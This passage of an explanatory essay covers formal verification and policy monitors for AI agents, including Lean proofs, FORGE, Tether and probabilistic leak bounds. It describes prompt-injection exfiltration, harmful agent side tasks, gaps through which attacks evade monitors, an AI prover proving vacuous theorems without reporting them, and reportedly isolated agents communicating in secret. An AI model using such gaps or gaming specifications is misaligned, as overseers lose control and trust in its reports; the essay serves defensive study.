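Torlak spent 505 hours on proving and produced 21,747 lines, or about 43 lines an hour. At that rate, the 6.5 million lines for Signal would take one person about 75 years of full-time work. The comparison is rough because AI models probably write longer proofs than Torlak would, but no company would have paid for the Signal proofs if people had to write them. Smaller projects benefit too. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and use two commercial AI provers to write the proofs, which Lean then checks. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, says in the presentation by Lean that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it."

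Lean's kernel checks these proofs, so people need to read only the statements they prove. *signal shot pre launch*, a presentation about a related plan to verify Signal's code, describes the compression library lean-zip as proved correct. Its theorem is that decompression recovers the original data, which would also be true of a "compression" program that leaves its input unchanged. The theorem doesn't establish that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. The library also passed a test suite, which is better evidence on those points.

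A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that the theorem is true whatever the program does. Suppose an AI agent proves the following about the retailer's engine, "If the engine allows an unapproved refund of *a* dollars, then 500 − *a* ≥ 0." If *a* is a natural number in Lean, this theorem doesn't establish the $500 limit it appears to state. Subtraction stops at zero, so 500 − 9,000 is 0 and the conclusion holds for every refund. The kernel would accept a proof of it even for an engine that allows everything.

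The conditions of a theorem can have the same effect. Torlak's theorems assume that no group belongs to itself, even indirectly, which is reasonable. Suppose someone adds the condition that every group belongs to some larger group. Each condition makes sense separately, but no finite set of groups can satisfy both, because any chain of memberships must either end or loop back. A theorem with both conditions would not apply to any company that has groups. An AI agent trained to get proofs accepted has no incentive to report this problem, because such theorems are the easiest to prove.

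To catch these mistakes, the retailer can require, alongside each theorem, a concrete request that meets all its conditions. It can also put a known bug back into the engine and check whether the proof still goes through, which would expose the subtraction mistake. If a specification can run, like Cedar's Lean model, people can also try it on examples and compare it with other programs. A theorem that requires a program to be right in both directions is harder to satisfy by accident. For example, SymCert's analyses have to be both sound and complete, so an analyser that always gives the same answer fails.

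Deciding what to prove is slow even for experts. When the Cedar team added dates and times to the language, updating its formal definition took 26 days, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous. A developer who was new to Lean extended SymCert and its proofs to the new feature in 8 days. AI provers can speed up the second task much more easily than the first.

How much a reviewer has to read depends on the system. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need more than three working weeks to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs. The Lean definition of how Cedar combines its policies into a decision fits on a single screen, and a security engineer could check it in one short sitting.

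## Whether the policy engine sees what the agent does

A policy engine can evaluate an action only by the description it receives, even if the engine has been proved correct. Suppose the retailer gives an agent a terminal to prepare a weekly sales report, and the agent tries to run `python weekly.py`. A policy can allow or forbid this command, but the command's text doesn't show whether the script adds up sales figures or posts the customer database on a website. If the policy allows the command, customer records can leave the company even though the engine works correctly.

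### Reference monitors

The idea of a checkpoint that every action has to pass goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them could write programs for it. A malicious user could therefore attack the operating system that kept the secret files apart from the rest. A reference monitor is a component that stands between programs and data to prevent this. It has to meet three requirements:

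- It checks every action.
- The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough to verify.

An agent with a terminal is much like Anderson's malicious user, because it writes and runs its own programs. The retailer's gateway fails as a reference monitor if the agent has another route to the payment tool or can edit the file that contains the policy. A reference monitor must also be small, which favours engines with short definitions, like Cedar.

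Anderson also argued that hiring people to break into a system can't verify that it is secure, because if one team fails, another might still find a way in. At the time, professional "tiger teams" did this work, and every known attempt had succeeded.

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still make bad decisions if it checks every action without access to the facts that make an action harmful.

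### Labels that follow the data

Whether a call to `send_email` leaks anything depends on where the email's text came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an outside document with planted instructions, then a confidential file, and then emails an outside address. The same call would be harmless if the agent had read only public documents.

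Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. The events are messages, tool calls and the results of tool calls. Policies are sets of rules in Datalog, the database language from which Rego derives. Adapted to the retailer, one of them looks like this:

```
Untrusted(e) :- FromOutside(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Private(e)   :- CustomerRecord(e).
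Private(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a)      :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Private(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is untrusted if it comes from outside or depends on an untrusted event. Because this definition refers to itself, it covers chains of any length, such as one from a stranger's email through a summary and a draft to the final message. The last rule denies an outgoing message that depends on both untrusted text and a customer record.

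Information-flow labels extend these yes-or-no marks to scales. A label might combine a level of confidentiality, with Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and a level of integrity, with Trusted < Untrusted. When data from two sources mix, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. For example,

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

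A summary of a customer record and a stranger's email is both sensitive and untrusted, because its label is the join of the labels on its inputs. A join is never lower than either one, so an agent can't remove a label by mixing the data with something harmless.

Labels can easily spread too far. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so FORGE links each of the model's messages to the whole conversation before it. Palumbo and colleagues measured how much this hinders agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of tool calls. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o and used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of results.

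| Policy in FORGE | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action once untrusted text is in the context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Checks on each action and the origin of its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Labelling the whole context stopped nearly all the attacks, but also more than half of the useful work. The more detailed policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. An agent can then pay a bill after reading a stranger's email, provided the account number didn't come from that email. This policy almost doubled the number of completed tasks with about the same security, though it still blocked a quarter of the tasks that the agent could do without it.

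FORGE guarantees that an action never executes if the policy denies it, provided that every relevant action goes through FORGE and the facts it works from are correct. Sankar and colleagues' engine depends on much the same conditions. Both conditions can fail. FORGE doesn't cover network traffic outside the software libraries it instruments, and in the AgentDojo tests it didn't check the agent's final written answer. When Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the attack success rate fell to 0.2%, and all the remaining successful attacks worked through that answer.

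### How Tether infers what a command does

FORGE has to know in advance what each tool does. That works for a refund tool but not for a terminal, where one command can start a script that reads, changes and sends any number of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) observes a command's effects instead of interpreting its text. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind or Google.

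Tether runs each command in a sandbox, where changes to files go into a disposable layer on top of the real ones. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact a server. A proxy holds back outgoing network traffic. Isolate translates the record into eleven kinds of abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and the engine checks these against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

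System calls don't show exactly which data went where, so Isolate reports a copy whenever a script reads one file and then writes another, even if the script wrote only today's date. This is an over-approximation, like the warehouse robot's world model.

The engine keeps a state ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the language model has seen so far. P is the agent's privilege, either user or administrator. σ assigns a label to each file and network address. (It also labels attributes such as a file's size, since these can carry information too.) The main actions change the state as follows:

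| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| read *f* | T becomes T ⊔ σ(*f*) |
| write *f* | σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ T |
| copy *f* to *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*), joined with a label for *g*'s folder |
| combine *f*₁ and *f*₂ into *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*₁) ⊔ σ(*f*₂), joined with the folder's label |
| delete *f* | σ(*f*) becomes the lowest label |
| upload *f* | no change |

Copying a file does not change T, because the file's contents never pass through the language model. So an agent can move a sensitive file to another folder and still upload a public one afterwards.

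Sistla and colleagues illustrate the system with a confidential list of servers, labelled Sensitive, and a status report, labelled Public. In simplified form, the policy allows the upload of a file *f* only if σ(*f*) is Public. The agent proposes three commands:

1. Upload the report to GitHub. The report is Public, so the engine allows the upload.
2. Copy the server list over the report. No rule forbids this, so the engine allows it, and the report's label becomes Sensitive.
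3. Upload the report to GitHub again. The engine denies the upload.

The agent types the same text for both uploads, so an engine that checks only the current request must treat them the same way. If the agent copies the list to a temporary file and then to the report, the label carries over to each copy and the same rule blocks the upload. Dogwood, which keeps a log of events but no labels on files, would need another rule for each additional copy. Tether still allows the agent to upload an unrelated file that it copied from a public template.

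### What the Lean proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean, so the engine runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. Four of the theorems hold for every policy and every system of labels:

- If one of a policy's own rules denies an action, adding permissive rules can't reverse the denial.
- A policy can require another policy, and no rule, default or exception can then allow what the required policy denies.
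- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the state unchanged.

These theorems make large policies easier to put together. If every other team's policy requires the security team's policy against leaks, the security team's policy overrides the others, as a forbid policy does in Cedar. But the theorems don't guarantee that a policy is good, since a policy that allows everything satisfies all four.

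Evidence about a particular policy comes from a separate set of proofs. For their experiments, Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved that seven invariants hold after any sequence of allowed actions, however long:

- Secret data never enter the agent's context, provided that none were there at the start.
- After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent can't gain administrator privileges.
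- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After seeing such data, it can't change protected files at all, except for cache files.
- Secret data stay on local machines, and Sensitive data reach only those and the application's own services.
- No data go to a host on the blocklist.
- If a task comes with a list of permitted hosts, the agent can't contact others outside the local network and the application's services.

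The proofs use induction on the length of the trace. For Secret data, suppose the confidentiality level of T is at most Sensitive. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy denies either action if its source is Secret. The join of two levels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so no allowed action raises T to Secret.

That alone would describe only the labels. If the copying rule mistakenly labeled every copy Public, the agent could read a copy of a Secret file while T stayed low. The invariants about Secret data and leaks therefore also refer to the data's actual path through the abstract actions, independently of the labels. The proof has to show that labels follow the data as it moves, and a faulty copying rule would make the proof fail.

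Sistla and colleagues used a language model to look for each proof or for a counterexample, and Lean checked the result. These proofs cover whole traces, which is an advance over the containment queries that Cedar and OpenShell support, since those cover one request at a time. But the proofs are about abstract actions and do not establish whether Isolate reports the right ones.

### Results on recorded runs

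Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a system administration benchmark, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of work on live software services. The agent did only its assigned task in the benign runs and also pursued a harmful side task in the harmful ones. For comparison, they ran Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same runs. They tried it both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

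| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Benign runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour the command line doesn't reveal, and it could give different verdicts on the same run. With Tether's policy, it blocked fewer benign runs than Tether did, but it also let through requests to hosts that the policy didn't permit. Its weakness showed mainly on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena it missed only 2 of 145 attacks and wrongly blocked 23 benign runs, a third of Tether's 69.

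Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 denials correct. That is defensible under their policy, but installing an ordinary software package can change a protected file, and a user whose installation fails will see the denial as an error. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files whether or not it uses their contents.

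The perfect score on harmful runs is partly a result of how the researchers selected the runs. They kept only runs that they could replay, in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. They also excluded attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges, such as an agent adding a malicious line to a program it is supposed to edit. Tether would allow that edit. Auto Mode might have caught some of the excluded attacks, but its score does not reflect this.

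The excluded group is large. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. The base for these percentages appears to be the replayable runs they left out of the main test, though their wording is loose. Tether can already block background processes and databases altogether, but Sistla and colleagues don't report how many benign runs this would stop, and much ordinary software work needs a database.

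The policy also had an advantage over one written for unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers tuned its 24 rules on the same benchmarks they used for scoring. A language model drafted the policy, and the researchers ran it on traces from the benchmarks and revised it until it kept the seven invariants without blocking too much. They set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from the description of the legitimate work, without using the harmful side tasks, but the error rates could well be higher in a new company.

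### One harmful run in 10,000

Harmful runs made up 18% of the test, which is far more than most companies should expect. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is harmful and that Tether's error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 runs, it blocks the harmful one and 4.7% of the 9,999 benign ones, which is about 470. The probability that a blocked run is harmful is then

1 / (1 + 470) ≈ 0.2%.

In the benchmark, the same calculation gives 344 / (344 + 74), or 82%. Tether is equally accurate in both cases, and only the share of harmful runs differs. If an employee spends two minutes on each blocked run, finding one attack takes almost 16 hours. The employee will probably start approving everything long before then. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

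By the same arithmetic, Auto Mode with Tether's policy would block about 350 benign runs in 10,000 and miss roughly one attack in nine.

How much the 470 blocks matter depends on what happens after each one. An agent that learns why it was denied can often find a permitted way to finish its task without involving a person. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that look up drug side effects in a US government database and need a supervisor's approval first. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. When FORGE was running, it blocked 40 queries, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct, and the average trial took 67 seconds, compared with 59 without FORGE.

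Every block in that system was justified and had an obvious remedy. The same is true of blocking a search that opens secret files, since the agent can search a smaller folder. But if the task requires a change that the policy forbids, there is no such remedy and a person has to decide. The 470 is an upper limit on how often that happens.

### Labels that are only probable

People assign Tether's labels by writing rules such as "files with this name are Secret". Nobody can label every email and document this way, so companies use classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to contain personal data. The simplest way to use the estimate is to round it to yes or no. Suppose an agent wants to send two messages to an outside service, and a classifier gives them a 45% and a 25% chance of naming a confidential client. With a cut-off at 50%, both count as harmless, yet the chance that at least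 one names the client could be as high as 70%.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, carry the probabilities through the whole run instead, and compare only the final risk with a limit. In their example, an agent removes sensitive passages from file *a*, combines the result with file *b* and sends it to a supplier. File *a* is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file *b* with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The supplier receives sensitive data if

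(*a* is sensitive and the redaction fails) or *b* is sensitive.

If the three events are independent, the first part has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may be connected, for example if the tool fails on exactly the kind of data that *a* contains. The probability that *a* is sensitive and the redaction fails can then be as high as the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.1. The total risk is highest if this never happens when *b* is sensitive, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one if it assumed independence but block it if it assumed the worst case.

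Finding the worst case exactly means considering every combination of facts. With 60 yes-or-no facts there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, fewer than 2,000 numbers, and search for the highest risk these numbers allow under certain conditions. Every real probability distribution meets the conditions, so the search can't miss the true worst case. But some numbers that meet them don't come from any distribution, so the answer may be too high. The method is therefore sound in the same sense as a neural network verifier, and any error makes it more likely to block an action.

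On 197 sequences of terminal commands, the method identified every transfer whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit and raised no false alarms, at limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. Simulations that assumed independence found 60% to 70% of these transfers. Each check took 0.2 seconds on average. These results show that the approximation is close to the exact worst case, but they don't show that it prevents real leaks, because the researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random. They also left out the more complex cases, for which they couldn't compute the exact answer.

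The bound also becomes useless in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 20 × 5% = 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. A monitor that relies on the worst case has to block the transfer unless someone supplies information about how the files are related.

A more serious problem for security is the assumption that attackers can't change how often a tool fails. The 10% failure rate comes from tests on sample documents. An attacker who writes one of the documents can look for wording that the classifier misses, and for that document the failure rate may be close to 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that it could hold if the classifier receives only trusted inputs or is robust to an attacker's changes. The assumption is much more plausible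 for accidental mistakes by an honest agent than for prompt injection.

### From a theorem to a real run

Suppose the retailer wants to conclude that its agent, in the real world, never sends Secret data to an outside server. Call this invariant I, write *r* for a real run, and write α(*r*) for the sequence of abstract actions that Isolate reports for it. The conclusion follows from four premises, which have very different support in Tether:

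| Premise | Support in Tether |
|---|---|
| Every abstract trace that the policy allows satisfies I | proved in Lean |
| The engine allows an action only if the policy does | the engine runs the definitions used in the proofs, and the researchers trust Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Every effect passes the engine before it happens | assumed of the operating system, the sandbox and the proxy |
| Isolate misses no effect that matters to I | tested |

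To see why they are enough, suppose that *r* breaks I by sending Secret data to an outside server. Isolate misses no relevant effect, so α(*r*) also contains a transfer of these data to an outside server and breaks I. Every effect passes through the engine before it happens, so the engine must have allowed the actions in α(*r*). The engine allows only what the policy allows, and every trace the policy allows satisfies I, so α(*r*) satisfies I, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no real run breaks I.

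The argument still holds if Isolate reports flows that never happened, because these can only lead to more denials, but it fails if Isolate misses a single flow. It also assumes the initial labels are correct. If nobody labels a new export of the customer database as Secret, the agent can publish it without violating I.

The engine still requires some trust, though not much, and it would require more if the developers moved to a faster version in another language. They would then need to prove that the new version behaves the same as the old one or, as with Cedar, run daily tests that compare the two.

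A policy engine can check all of an agent's effects only if the agent is isolated, and isolation can fail. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had been communicating with one another. A policy engine that checked each agent's approved tool calls would have had no record of those messages.

Isolate is the hardest part to be sure of, because Linux offers many ways to move data from one file to another. Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations with known labels, carried them out by various means, and compared the engine's labels and decisions with the correct ones. Adversarial testing also exposed gaps in Isolate, which they fixed. Both kinds of test improve the software, but Anderson's point about tiger teams applies to both. A proof would need a formal semantics for the system calls and for the programs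 that use them. This is a large but realistic job, because all of it is software.

The retailer can also make the premise easier to satisfy by giving its agent fewer abilities. If the refund agent can only call a refund tool, the abstract action "refund $900 on order 1182" is nearly the same as its effect. Engineers then have to check that this one tool pays the requested amount, in the right currency and to the right customer. If the agent also had a terminal, they would have to account for everything a Linux program can do.
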